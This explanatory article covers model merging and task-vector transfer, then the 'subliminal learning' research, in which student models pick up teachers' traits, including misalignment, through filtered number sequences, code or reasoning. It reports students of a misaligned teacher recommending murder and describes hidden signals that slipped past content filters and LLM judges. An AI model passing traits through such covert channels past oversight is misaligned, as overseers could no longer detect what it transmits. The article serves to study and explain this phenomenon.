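| Feed-forward units | Reordering |
| Attention heads in a layer | Reordering, or splitting one head into weighted copies |
| Weights inside one head | Any invertible change to one matrix, if its partner undoes it |
| Residual stream | Any rotation or reflection, applied throughout the model |

An attention head computes a score for how much each token should draw on another. It multiplies one token's "query" by the other token's "key", and only the product matters. Suppose a tiny head has query and key weights of 1, while the same head in another model has query and key weights of −1. Both heads give identical scores, but averaging them sets both weights to 0, and the merged head treats all tokens alike. Reordering heads can't fix this, because the mismatch is inside the head.

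The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, and that every layer reads from and adds to. Many language models normalize it with RMSNorm, which divides the list by its typical size. A rotation G doesn't change that size, so

RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x)G.

One can therefore rotate a model's whole residual stream, provided every layer's weights rotate with it. Models that use LayerNorm have the same symmetry after a simple rewriting of their weights. Ordinary hidden units don't allow this, because the nonlinear activation function acts on each unit separately.

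Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to these cases. They solve exactly for the rotation that brings the two models' residual-stream weights closest together. They then pair attention heads by comparing products such as query times key, which don't depend on how the weights inside a head are arranged. Their more powerful method, learned matching, starts from this alignment and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss of the interpolated model. Only the alignment changes, so the original models still compute almost or exactly the same functions. They reported the first straight lines with low or zero barriers between independently trained Vision Transformers, which classify images, and between GPT-2 models.

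Li and Shen (2026) note in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that earlier successes mostly involved models with at most tens of millions of weights, trained on fairly small datasets. Earlier methods also adjusted only one of the two models. Li and Shen learn transformations for both at once, so that each moves towards a line between them. They learn only the continuous changes, such as rotations, and keep the order of heads and units found by weight matching, because learning that order was too inefficient for large models.

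With this method, language models with 160 million weights had barriers close to zero on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and Shen believe this is the first such result at that size. A large Vision Transformer, ViT-L, stayed above 69 percent accuracy on ImageNet along the whole line. Li and Shen describe the barriers for language models with over a billion weights as small.

These results weaken the claim that language models can be merged only if they descend from one checkpoint. But a low barrier on general text means only that the merged model predicts such text about as well as the originals do. It doesn't show that the merged model combines different skills, which is engineers' usual goal in merging and was difficult for ZipIt.

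### Moving a task vector to another base model

Task arithmetic raises a related problem when a company releases a new base model. Users who have many fine-tuned versions of the old model would save a lot of training if they could add the old task vectors to the new one, but the weights of the two models may not correspond.

Alignment offers a simple solution when the two bases differ only in the order of their units. If π reorders the weights of base A to match base B, then

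π(θ_ft − θ_A) = π(θ_ft) − π(θ_A),

so an engineer can find π from the two base models and apply it to the task vector. In the |x| example, the vector (1, 0) doubles the original network's response to positive inputs. Added unchanged to the swapped twin, it deletes the response to negative inputs. Reordered to (0, 1), it has the intended effect.

Real base models also differ in what they have learned. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) considers two bases with the same architecture but different pretraining data or training settings. As its title indicates, the method filters the task vector by the signs of gradients. To first order, changing a weight lowers the loss only if the change has the opposite sign to the loss gradient, so the method can use gradients to identify the parts of a borrowed vector that would raise the loss. Computing these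 gradients requires some task data, unlike matching by weights alone.

Bases of different sizes present a further difficulty, since their weight matrices don't have the same shape. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) introduces a method called THESEUS that compares how an update affects each model's internal features rather than comparing the weights. It finds rotations that line up the features of the two models and uses them to translate the update, with no further training. For one layer, such a translation can take the form

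τ_B = Q_out τ_A Q_inᵀ,

where Q_in converts features entering the layer in model A into the corresponding features in model B, and Q_out does the same for features leaving it. The formula first converts B's features into A's, then applies the old update, and finally converts the result back. If B is wider than A, some directions in B have no counterpart in A. The old task vector contains no information about what should happen there, so the problem has no unique solution.

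THESEUS transferred task vectors between models with different widths and different pretraining data, and did better than the vision and language baselines. Beating those baselines is a weaker result than matching a model fine-tuned directly from the new base, which is what an engineer would otherwise use. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) addresses almost the same problem. It assumes that both bases have the same general design but allows different widths, and it constructs an update for each layer of the new model without fine-tuning it.

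All these methods transfer between models with related designs, so they don't show that a task vector can move between arbitrary models. Success also depends on whether the new base model has features that the old update can use.

### What alignment costs

A shared checkpoint provides matching coordinates for free. Independently trained models need extra work after training, and the more powerful methods need more data.

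| Method | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight matching | None | Seconds to a few minutes for ResNets |
| Activation matching | At most one pass over the training data | One run of each network over the data |
| REPAIR | About 5,000 training examples | Runs of the originals and the average |
| ZipIt | Unlabelled images from each task | About a second of matching for a small ResNet |
| Learned matching for transformers | Data for computing the loss | Gradient descent through the merged model |

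The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. Stoica and colleagues merged four ResNet-50s trained on different collections of dogs, pets and birds. With all but the last layer merged, average accuracy was 16.8 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for the separate networks, so the merged network kept about 22 percent of their accuracy. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added eight task vectors from one checkpoint to a small CLIP model, it kept 76.5 percent. The networks and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large even though the CLIP experiment combined twice as many tasks.

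Alignment alone probably can't close that gap, since Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' task vectors failed to combine even when the networks started from the same random weights. Reordering or rotating a network doesn't create the features that pretraining supplies. Alignment can often replace a common ancestor when two models have learned the same task, but fine-tuning from one checkpoint remains the safer choice for models with different skills.

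## The 2025 finding that traits pass through unrelated data

In July 2025, *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that distillation can pass a model's hidden traits to a student through unrelated data, but only when both models have the same base model. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* the following April. It widened the condition to also include behaviourally matched base models, meaning that one of them first learned to imitate the other's outputs.

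### From a teacher's preference to a student's

All the language-model experiments follow the same steps:

1. Choose a reference model, such as GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI.
2. Turn a copy of it into a teacher with some trait, either by fine-tuning or with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation.
3. Collect the teacher's answers to requests that have nothing to do with the trait.
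4. Remove answers that have the wrong format or relate to the trait.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the reference model, the student, on the remaining answers.
6. Ask the student questions that would reveal the trait.

The filter in step 4 has to catch associations as well as direct mentions. The researchers count the number 33 as related to France because it is the country's telephone code.

In the main experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. This teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences. A filter accepted only answers made up of digits, spaces and basic punctuation, 16 characters in total, and removed between 23 and 38 percent of the answers across the various teachers tested. The researchers drew 10,000 of the remaining answers and trained a student copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them for ten passes. They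 then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 200 times each. It named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training.

The other four animals and all five trees in the experiment gave similar results. Numbers from a teacher without a system prompt had no comparable effect, so training on numbers does not produce such shifts by itself. Numbers from teachers that preferred other animals did not make the target animal more common either, and often made it rarer. Teachers that acquired their preference through fine-tuning also passed it on. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect.

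The shift was smaller when the researchers asked for children's stories or gave multiple-choice questions, and a few students did not move towards their teacher at all on these tests. Training also made the student of the eagle teacher score four percentage points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding.

Python code also transmitted the traits. The teachers filled in short programs and were told to leave out comments and use plain variable names. The filter first removed every program that contained the target word, 2.5 to 5.4 percent of the total. GPT-4.1 then looked for subtler references and found them in less than 1 percent. Students trained on the remaining 10,814 programs still shifted towards their teachers' preferred animals and trees.

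Results were less consistent with open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with every animal it already named at least 2 percent of the time. A few, such as cat, penguin and phoenix, showed large effects, but most showed weak or negative ones. The results became more consistent when the researchers put a short number sequence before each question, which made the test look more like the training data. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, named the target animal 31 percent more often on average, compared with 8 percent less often after training on ordinary numbers.

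The choice of animal can therefore make the effect look more reliable than it is. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* reports one of the most striking results for Qwen2.5-7B, a rise from 3.1 to 91.1 percent, but that result is for cats, one of the few animals that had worked well for Cloud and colleagues.

### Misalignment through numbers and reasoning

Besides the harmless preference for owls, the researchers tested a trait that matters for safety. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned well outside programming, for instance hostile in ordinary conversation. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in this way to create a misaligned teacher, then had it continue number sequences. They removed every answer that contained any of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666, or 187, the section of California's penal code on murder.

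Two more teachers served as controls. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with users requesting it for educational purposes. Training on this version leaves a model aligned.

In a second version, the teachers solved grade-school mathematics problems and wrote out their reasoning. The filter removed wrong answers and any reasoning that GPT-4.1 scored below 78 out of 100 for alignment. The table shows how much the filter removed and how often students gave misaligned answers to eight neutral prompts, such as a remark about feeling bored.

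| Teacher's training data | Reasoning removed | Misaligned after numbers | Misaligned after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 56% | almost 10% | about 8% |
| Secure code | 23% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Insecure code, on request | 12% | under 1% | under 1% |

GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers before this training. In some answers, the insecure-code teacher's students recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity, which is far more extreme than anything in the filtered data. On TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, the student trained on that teacher's numbers gave false answers 2 percent more often.

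The researchers measured these rates with questions that ended in a request for the format the student had seen in training, such as one word per line for students trained on numbers. They added the requests because doing so increased the effect, so the students would probably have given fewer misaligned answers in ordinary conversation.

### Could the filters have missed something?

In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the data contained clues the filters missed. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not pick out those linked to a trait better than chance.

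Cloud and colleagues also put the training examples into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training the model on them, a method called in-context learning. The model did not reliably name the target animal more often, even with the entire dataset in the prompt. This evidence is useful but indirect, because a model may learn less from reading examples than from ten passes of training on them.

The judge could barely distinguish the misaligned teacher's reasoning from an aligned teacher's in the mathematics data. At the chosen threshold, it would also have rejected 37 percent of the aligned teacher's answers. The weak distinction could mean that the reasoning showed no misalignment, or that the judge was poor at spotting it. The researchers therefore read borderline examples themselves. In one, the teacher correctly worked out how far a night guard walks around a warehouse, and its reasoning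 contained nothing sinister.

The strongest evidence against hidden clues in the numbers comes from training other models on the same data. If the numbers contained some ordinary reference to owls, a model from a different family should be able to learn from it too.

### Which models transmit to each other

Cloud and colleagues tested every teacher-student pairing among OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. In a separate experiment, they paired GPT-4.1 nano with Qwen2.5-7B. They used only animal preferences that each model in a pair could pass to a copy of itself, so one model's inability to transmit or learn a preference could not explain a failure.

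Students reliably picked up the preference from a teacher of their own model type. Among the 12 pairings of different OpenAI models, the preference passed only from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably transmit it to each other.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the exception to a common origin. They cite a May 2025 podcast interview with Michelle Pokrass, who led the work on GPT-4.1 at OpenAI, for the claim that GPT-4.1 shares an initialization with GPT-4o, while its mini and nano versions do not. In their July 2025 summary, they write more specifically that the two models were probably trained from the same checkpoint. The merging experiments showed how much the difference between a shared initialization and a shared checkpoint can matter. OpenAI has not published the training records that would show which description is correct.

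If GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do have a common ancestor, the transmission between them is more informative than the successes between identical copies. They are different finished models, so the student's weights evidently don't have to match the teacher's original weights exactly. But models from one company may also share training data and methods, which could contribute to the effect.

The failures are also limited evidence. Each pairing of OpenAI models had only five runs, each with a different animal, so the grid could easily have missed weak transfer of the kind Tang and colleagues later reported. OpenAI also does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives as its reason for studying open-weight models instead.

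### Why imitation pulls a copy towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that connects the effect to a shared starting point. The derivation is simplest for a student that minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let D be a small update that turns one copy into the teacher. Let f(θ) be the list of a model's outputs on all the student's training inputs. The Jacobian J is a matrix that contains the rate at which each of these outputs changes with each weight, measured at θ₀. To first order, the teacher's outputs are

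f(θ₀ + D) ≈ f(θ₀) + JD.

The vector JD is the trace that the teacher's update leaves in the data. The student's loss is ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + D)‖², and its gradient at θ₀ is approximately −JᵀJD. A gradient step of size α therefore moves the student by

Δ ≈ αJᵀJD.

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with D:

D · Δ ≈ αDᵀJᵀJD = α‖JD‖².

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it, whatever inputs it trains on.

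The same result applies to the trait. Suppose the teacher's update was itself a gradient step of size ε on some loss L_T, for instance one that rewards answers about owls, so that D = −ε∇L_T(θ₀). The student's step then changes that loss by about

∇L_T(θ₀) · Δ = −(α/ε)‖JD‖².

The student improves on the teacher's objective without access to the teacher's training data or loss. The only exception is when JD is zero, meaning the update has no first-order effect on the outputs the student imitates.

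Language models usually train with cross-entropy, a loss on probabilities, instead of squared error. The step then becomes αJᵀMJD, where the matrix M describes how the output probabilities change with the model's raw scores. M never makes the inner product negative, so the conclusion still holds. However, the inner product can now also be zero if the teacher's update raised every score for an input by the same amount, because that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

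A model with two weights, q and k, is enough to show the effect. Suppose the student imitates the teacher's public output, qk, and the hidden answer, q, stands for the trait. The teacher and student both start with weights (1, 1). Training raises the teacher's hidden answer with the update D = (0.2, 0), which also raises its public output from 1 to 1.2.

At the starting weights, J is (1, 1), because a small increase in either weight raises qk by the same amount. JD is then 0.2, and with α = 0.5 the student's step is 0.5 × 0.2 × (1, 1) = (0.1, 0.1). The student's hidden answer rises from 1 to 1.1, although it trained only on the public output. The inner product of the two updates is 0.02, which equals α‖JD‖². The student's public output is now 1.21 rather than the 1.2 given by the first-order formula, which leaves out curvature.

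If the public output were k alone, J would be (0, 1) and JD would be zero. The two models' public outputs would already match, so the student's hidden answer would stay at 1.

### When the starting weights differ

Now let the teacher start from θ_T and the student from θ_S, with Jacobians J_T and J_S. The student's step becomes

Δ ≈ αJ_Sᵀ(m + J_T D), where m = f(θ_T) − f(θ_S),

and its inner product with the teacher's update is

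D · Δ ≈ α[(J_S D) · m + (J_S D) · (J_T D)].

The first term comes from the mismatch m, the difference between the two models' outputs before the teacher acquired its trait. The second term contains two different Jacobians, so it is no longer a squared length. Either term can be negative, so the guarantee no longer holds.

When the update D is small, the mismatch dominates the student's step. Cloud and colleagues point out that the step is then almost the same as if the student had imitated the teacher before it was trained. The student mostly learns to imitate a different model, and the trait adds only a small correction.

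The two-weight example shows both problems. In each row of the table, the student imitates the same teacher, whose public output is 1.2, and takes one step with α = 0.5.

| Student's starting weights | Public output at the start | Student's step | Change in hidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | from 1 to 1.1 |
| (1, 1.5) | 1.5 | (−0.225, −0.15) | from 1 to 0.775 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (−0.1, −0.1) | from −1 to −1.1 |

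The student that starts at (1, 1.5) has a public output that is too high, so it lowers both weights, and its hidden answer falls while the teacher's rose. The student that starts at (−1, −1) has no mismatch, since its public output is also 1. But to raise that output it must make both weights more negative, so its hidden answer also falls.

Behavioural matching reduces the mismatch but doesn't necessarily make the Jacobians equal. The mismatch enters the student's training signal, much as the difference between two ancestors enters a task vector when the wrong ancestor is subtracted.

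### Digits learned from noise

Cloud and colleagues used the MNIST handwritten digits to test whether the effect exists outside language models. An earlier distillation experiment by Hinton and colleagues had shown that a student can learn to recognize the digit 3 from a teacher's scores on images of other digits. The new experiment removed both the digit scores and the digit images from the student's training.

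The network had two hidden layers of 256 units, one output for each of the ten digits, and some "auxiliary" outputs with no assigned meaning. The researchers gave it random weights and made two copies. They trained one copy, the teacher, on labelled digits for five passes, using only the ten digit outputs. This training also changed the auxiliary outputs, because they depend on the same hidden layers.

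The second copy, the student, then learned to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Its training data contained no digits or labels, and nobody trained its digit outputs. It still classified handwritten digits well above chance, and with enough auxiliary outputs it came close to the teacher's accuracy. This worked only when the student started from the teacher's initial random weights or, to a lesser extent, after behavioural matching.

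Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with three auxiliary outputs and 100 seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The students averaged 55 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 percent, so a single run is a poor estimate of the effect's typical strength.

Nearly all of a student's accuracy comes from changes to its hidden layers. In a similar experiment with one hidden layer, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* reports 75 percent accuracy for ordinary students. Students that could change only their hidden layer reached 73 percent, while those that could change only the weights of the auxiliary outputs stayed at 8 percent. A student's digit outputs can thus work without training, because they still have the same random weights that the teacher's digit outputs started from,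 and the hidden layer beneath them has changed in a similar way to the teacher's.

These students shared only random initial weights with their teachers, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had not been able to add task vectors successfully from such a start. Distillation may be less demanding because the student only has to follow one teacher, not combine several tasks. But averaging had also worked from random weights on MNIST, so the contrast between distillation and merging may be partly due to the easy task.

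### Beyond one small step

The theorem covers one small gradient step by each model, with the student imitating the teacher's complete outputs. The language model experiments, however, used thousands of sampled answers, a filter and many training steps. The theorem applies more directly to the fine-tuned teachers than to prompted ones like the owl teacher, whose preference came from a system prompt that left its weights unchanged. Applying it to prompted teachers takes an extra argument. For instance, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a prompt acts largely like a fixed vector added to the model's activations.

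The theorem also does not give the size of the effect. The inner product α‖JD‖² may be positive but far too small to change any answer. Cloud and colleagues expected it to be exactly zero only if someone had designed the training to make it zero, but it can be close to zero in ordinary networks.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained a network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then made a teacher by training a copy further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the original network and learned to imitate only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. With convolutional networks, which are standard for images, the student picked up essentially none of the swap. With a very narrow fully connected network, the student made the swap 41 percent as often as the teacher, and wider networks passed on less. A quantum neural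 network, the paper's main subject, passed on 95 percent.

All these students had the same starting weights as their teachers, so a shared starting point is not enough to produce a noticeable effect. The student's training data must also reveal the relevant part of the teacher's update.

The first-order approximation also fails when the teacher's update is large. In Zhang and Chen's version of the auxiliary-output experiment, students improved at first as training moved the teacher further from its initialization, because there was more to pass on, but they got worse beyond a certain distance.

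The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to later training steps, because after the first step the student is no longer at θ₀ and its Jacobian has changed. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* splits the later steps into a part that still cannot be negative and two error terms, one from the changing Jacobian and one from the other examples in the teacher's training. The argument that the non-negative part outweighs the errors over time depends on the assumption that these errors average out.

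Kitkana and Arora compared each of the student's imitation steps with the step that would most improve its digit recognition. The cosine similarity between the two was positive on 78 percent of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This slight agreement was essential to digit recognition. When the researchers removed it from every step, the students' accuracy fell to 10 percent, though they matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before.

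Training on sampled text departs from the theorem less than it might seem, because individual tokens are noisy but average out to the teacher's probabilities over many samples. Chen, Ding and colleagues confirmed in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) that, with enough data, sampled tokens and full probabilities gave a student almost the same first step. Filtering is harder to reconcile with the theorem because the remaining answers no longer follow the teacher's probabilities exactly.

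The theorem doesn't prove that a shared starting point is necessary. Without one, the mismatch could still happen to be small and the two Jacobians similar enough for the trait to pass. Cloud and colleagues' evidence for necessity comes from the pairings in their experiments where the trait didn't pass.

### A partial copy of the task vector

If the common starting point is a pretrained checkpoint, the teacher's update D is its task vector. Task arithmetic would add λD to another copy of the checkpoint. The first step of distillation instead adds αJᵀJD. Multiplying by JᵀJ gives more weight to the parts of D that strongly affect the outputs on the student's data and removes the parts that have no effect on them.

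In the two-weight example, the teacher's task vector is (0.2, 0) and the student's is (0.1, 0.1). The student has copied half of the teacher's change to q and has also changed k, which the teacher didn't change. More training on the public output wouldn't help much, because the student stops changing when qk reaches 1.2, with both weights at about 1.095. If the student also had to match an output equal to k, the only solution would be the teacher's exact weights, (1.2, 1). Training on more varied outputs can therefore make the student's copy complete.

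Zhang and Chen give a general formula for the part of the teacher's update that a student can recover from the outputs it imitates,

D_public = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹JD,

where I is the identity matrix and λ here is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With λ = 0, the formula gives (0.1, 0.1) for the two-weight example.

How long the student trains also affects how much it copies. Chen and colleagues studied this in a simplified setting, in which the teacher was a language model with one steering vector added to its activations, and the student could train only a vector of its own. To first order, after n steps of size η the student has recovered a fraction

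1 − (1 − ηs)ⁿ

of the teacher's vector in a given direction, where s measures how strongly that direction affects the outputs. If ηs is 0.1, the student recovers 90 percent after 22 steps. If ηs is 0.001, it recovers only about 2 percent in the same time.

The student trained for 10,000 steps on full probabilities from 500 number sequences and recovered 99 percent of the teacher's vector in the directions with the strongest effect and 77 percent in those with the weakest. It was still far from a full copy when trained on sampled tokens, even with tens of thousands of sequences. Recovering the weak directions takes many steps, and those steps also amplify the sampling noise.

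Ordinary students, which can change many weights, copy less. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares the shift in 30 students' activations with the shift that the system prompt caused in their teachers' activations. The students moved 26 percent of the way in the teacher's direction, and the cosine similarity between the two shifts was 0.63. Much of this similarity is not specific to the trait, because the teachers' shifts were nearly parallel to one another, with similarities of 0.88 to 0.98. When the part shared by the traits in each category was subtracted, the similarity was 0.31 with the student's own teacher and −0.15 with the other teachers in the category.

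## What carries the hidden signal

Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains why a student that imitates its teacher moves partly in the teacher's direction, but not which features of a list of numbers push a model towards owls or what changes inside the model when they do. Researchers proposed several answers in 2025 and 2026. Some looked for the signal in the data, either in particular numbers or in how often each number occurs. Others looked at the student's activations or the fine-tuning method. The answer would help predict whether the signal can pass between models without a common ancestor. A signal that depends on one model's accidental quirks should have no effect on an unrelated model, while a signal in ordinary statistics could affect any model.

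### Entangled tokens

A language model scores each possible next token v by the inner product u_v · h, where h is the vector of the model's final internal state and u_v is a fixed vector for that token. Pythia-160M has about 50,000 tokens, but h has only 768 numbers, so the token vectors can't all be perpendicular. In 2025, Zur and colleagues suggested that this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, links the scores of unrelated tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives "owl" and "087" as an example of these entangled tokens.

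Suppose a preference for owls moves h a distance δ in the direction of u_owl. The score of every other token v then changes by δ(u_v · u_owl). For example, if u_owl = (1, 0), u_087 = (0.6, 0.8) and δ = 0.5, the score of "owl" rises by 0.5 and the score of 087 rises by 0.3, so the teacher writes 087 a little more often. The inner product is the same in either order, so training a student to write 087 also raises its score for "owl".

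Several results count against entanglement as the main explanation. Schrodi and colleagues excluded entangled tokens from the training data, and students still picked up the trait. Blank and colleagues report that a student that has acquired a preference for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. A simple link between tokens should make "cat" a more likely answer whether the question asks for the favourite or the least favourite animal. Tang and colleagues found that the target animal's probability rose much more on questions about preferences than on unrelated prompts, such as sums.

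Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared entanglement with other explanations by looking at side effects. They trained students on the outputs of teachers with 30 different favourite colours, and then measured how much each student's probability rose for all 30 colours. For a teacher with trait z and a possible answer z′, the gain is

SL(z, z′) = E[ log p_after(z′ | q) − log p_before(z′ | q) ],

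where E averages over ten questions q, such as "What's your favorite color?" They did the same for cities, animals and trees. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's probability for green by more than its probability for emerald. Across 900 students of various kinds, another trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75 percent of cases.

A good explanation should predict this whole pattern of gains. The table shows how well four measures predicted it in twelve experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, after correcting for traits that tend to transmit or gain more than others. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

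| What the measure compares or tests | Correlation with the gains |
|---|---|
| Similarity of two traits' effects on the teacher's number probabilities | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| How much the numbers entangled with one trait reveal about another | −0.13 to 0.44 |
| Changes in number probabilities, weighted by entanglement | −0.04 to 0.29 |
| Effect of adding the teacher's activation shift to the student | 0.35 to 0.81 |

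The two measures based on entanglement did worst, and in several experiments they predicted nothing. All these students shared a checkpoint with their teachers, so the comparison doesn't cover unrelated models. If entanglement carried the signal, unrelated models should rarely transmit traits through numbers, because each model's token vectors would form different accidental pairs. This prediction fits the failures Cloud and colleagues saw, but several other explanations fit them too.

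### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues found the signal in what they call divergence tokens, the positions in the data where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. Suppose one teacher prefers owls, another cats and a third dogs. All three continue "145, 267" with 389, but the owl teacher then predicts 412 and the other two predict 417. Only the 412 gives a student information about which teacher it is imitating.

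Such positions are rare, but they provide most of what a student learns about the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, by Nief and colleagues, reports that the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the training loss. The effect also doesn't require random sampling from the teacher. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, while a preference for eagles transferred better when it sampled more randomly. They suspect that the difference depends on the teacher's confidence, because a confident teacher writes the revealing number every time, while an uncertain one reveals its preference only if sampling sometimes picks less likely numbers.

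Divergence tokens help explain why small edits can destroy the signal. Paraphrasing the teacher's data did so in Schrodi and colleagues' experiments, presumably because the rewording replaced those tokens. But paraphrasing is a defence only if the paraphrasing model has no trait of its own to pass on. Blank and colleagues had a Llama 3.1 8B model with a preference for tigers rewrite ordinary instruction data without changing its meaning. Students trained on the rewritten text picked up the preference, even after the researchers filtered out references to tigers.

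As Blank and colleagues point out, the main limitation of this account is that it shows where the signal is but not how a few unusual numbers make a student like owls. It does suggest why traits would transmit poorly between unrelated models. The predictions of a student from another family differ from the teacher's at many positions for reasons unrelated to owls, so the revealing positions would be a small share of what the student has to learn. In the theorem's terms, the mismatch between the two models would outweigh the trait.

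### Number frequencies

If the signal depends on a few choices in context, the order of the numbers should matter. Tang and colleagues tested this by destroying everything except how often each number occurs:

1. Take the first number from each of 10,000 completions by a teacher that loves some animal, and count how often each number occurs.
2. Let the original model, which doesn't have the preference, complete the same prompts.
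3. Replace every number in those completions with a random draw from the teacher's frequencies.
4. Train a student on the result.

The new sequences have no meaningful order and no connection to their prompts. Yet across four traits and three versions of Pythia-160M, they produced 40 to 92 percent as much transfer as the teacher's own sequences. In four OLMo models with a billion weights each, they produced only 5 to 36 percent as much transfer for the elephant trait.

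The Pythia result is surprising because shuffling had destroyed most of the effect in larger models. Cloud and colleagues had shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its responses in tests with GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues did similar tests with Qwen and Gemma. Both groups concluded that the signal lay in the structure of the sequences, not in specific numbers. Tang and colleagues kept even less information than shuffling does, so a gentler test can't explain the difference. It more likely comes from the models, since Pythia and OLMo had no instruction training and Pythia-160M is far smaller than any model in the shuffling tests.

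The share of the signal in the frequencies changed even within a single pretraining run. When the trait was a preference for dogs in Pythia-160M, the synthetic sequences kept about 62 percent of the transfer at the final checkpoint, but nearly all of it at steps 115,000 and 125,000. When Tang and colleagues combined teachers and students from different checkpoints, the share depended mostly on the teacher. Where the signal lies therefore varies between language models and can change during one model's training.

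Lecture notes from MIT describe a general account that could explain how slightly unusual number frequencies change a model's favourite animal. In this account, fine-tuning moves a model through a space of internal representations that all its outputs share, so weak correlations between the training examples and some unrelated behaviour can add up to a visible change. For example, a consistent push of 0.001 from each of 10,000 examples adds up to 10, while random pushes ten times as large typically add up to only about 1 because most of them cancel. On this view, training amplifies a tendency the model already had instead of teaching it something new.

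Number frequencies are also the easiest signal to imagine passing between unrelated models, since any model can learn to write one number more often than another. But learning those frequencies would change a student's favourite animal only if the student linked the numbers to the same animal as the teacher does. The synthetic sequences don't show why Pythia makes that link.

### One direction in the activations

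Blank and colleagues looked inside the models instead. They compared the residual stream, the list of numbers kept for each token, in a teacher with a system prompt such as "You love cats" and in the same model with a neutral prompt. The average difference is the teacher's vector,

v_teacher = E[ h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ],

where h is the residual stream at some layer and E averages over number prompts x. The student's vector, v_student, is the average change that fine-tuning makes to the same activations under a neutral prompt.

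The two vectors grew more similar in direction over the first 1,000 training steps. For students trained on ordinary numbers, the similarity stayed near 0.1. Part of the similarity came from what all number prompts have in common, but some trait-specific similarity remained after the researchers subtracted the part that different traits shared.

The researchers tested whether the vectors cause the transfer by adding or removing them at both ends of the process. They repeated the tests with a teacher whose preference for cats came from fine-tuning rather than a prompt. Its students named the cat 19 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for students of the prompted teacher.

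| Change to the usual procedure | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Remove v_teacher while the teacher writes numbers | Almost no transfer | No transfer |
| Add v_teacher to the original model while it writes numbers | Clear transfer | About half the preference |
| Add v_student to the original model, without training it | Clear preference | 58% of the preference |
| Cancel v_student in the trained student | Over half the preference gone | Over 80% gone |

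The vector also explains why a student acquires the trait by imitating the teacher's numbers. Adding half of v_teacher to the original model lowered its loss on the cat teacher's numbers from 0.73 to 0.68 per token, about a third of the improvement that the full cat prompt gives. A student trained only to predict numbers can therefore lower its loss by learning something close to v_teacher, which also makes it prefer cats when asked about animals.

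This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model name those animals, and none of the four preferences transferred to students. Adding the peacock vector did make the model name peacocks, and the student picked up that preference after ten passes of training, though not after two. Blank and colleagues also found that students learned random vectors from their teachers, even though the vectors had no visible effect on behaviour.

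Tang and colleagues question whether the vector explains why some teachers transmit a preference better than others. In Pythia, teachers whose vectors worked well also transmitted well, but this association disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly the teacher itself preferred the animal. The teacher's own preference is a simpler measure, but it doesn't always predict transmission. When teachers learned a love of bears from synthetic documents and supplied full probabilities instead of numbers, those whose documents stated the preference at the beginning passed on much less of it than those whose documents stated it at the end, though both groups were about equally biased.

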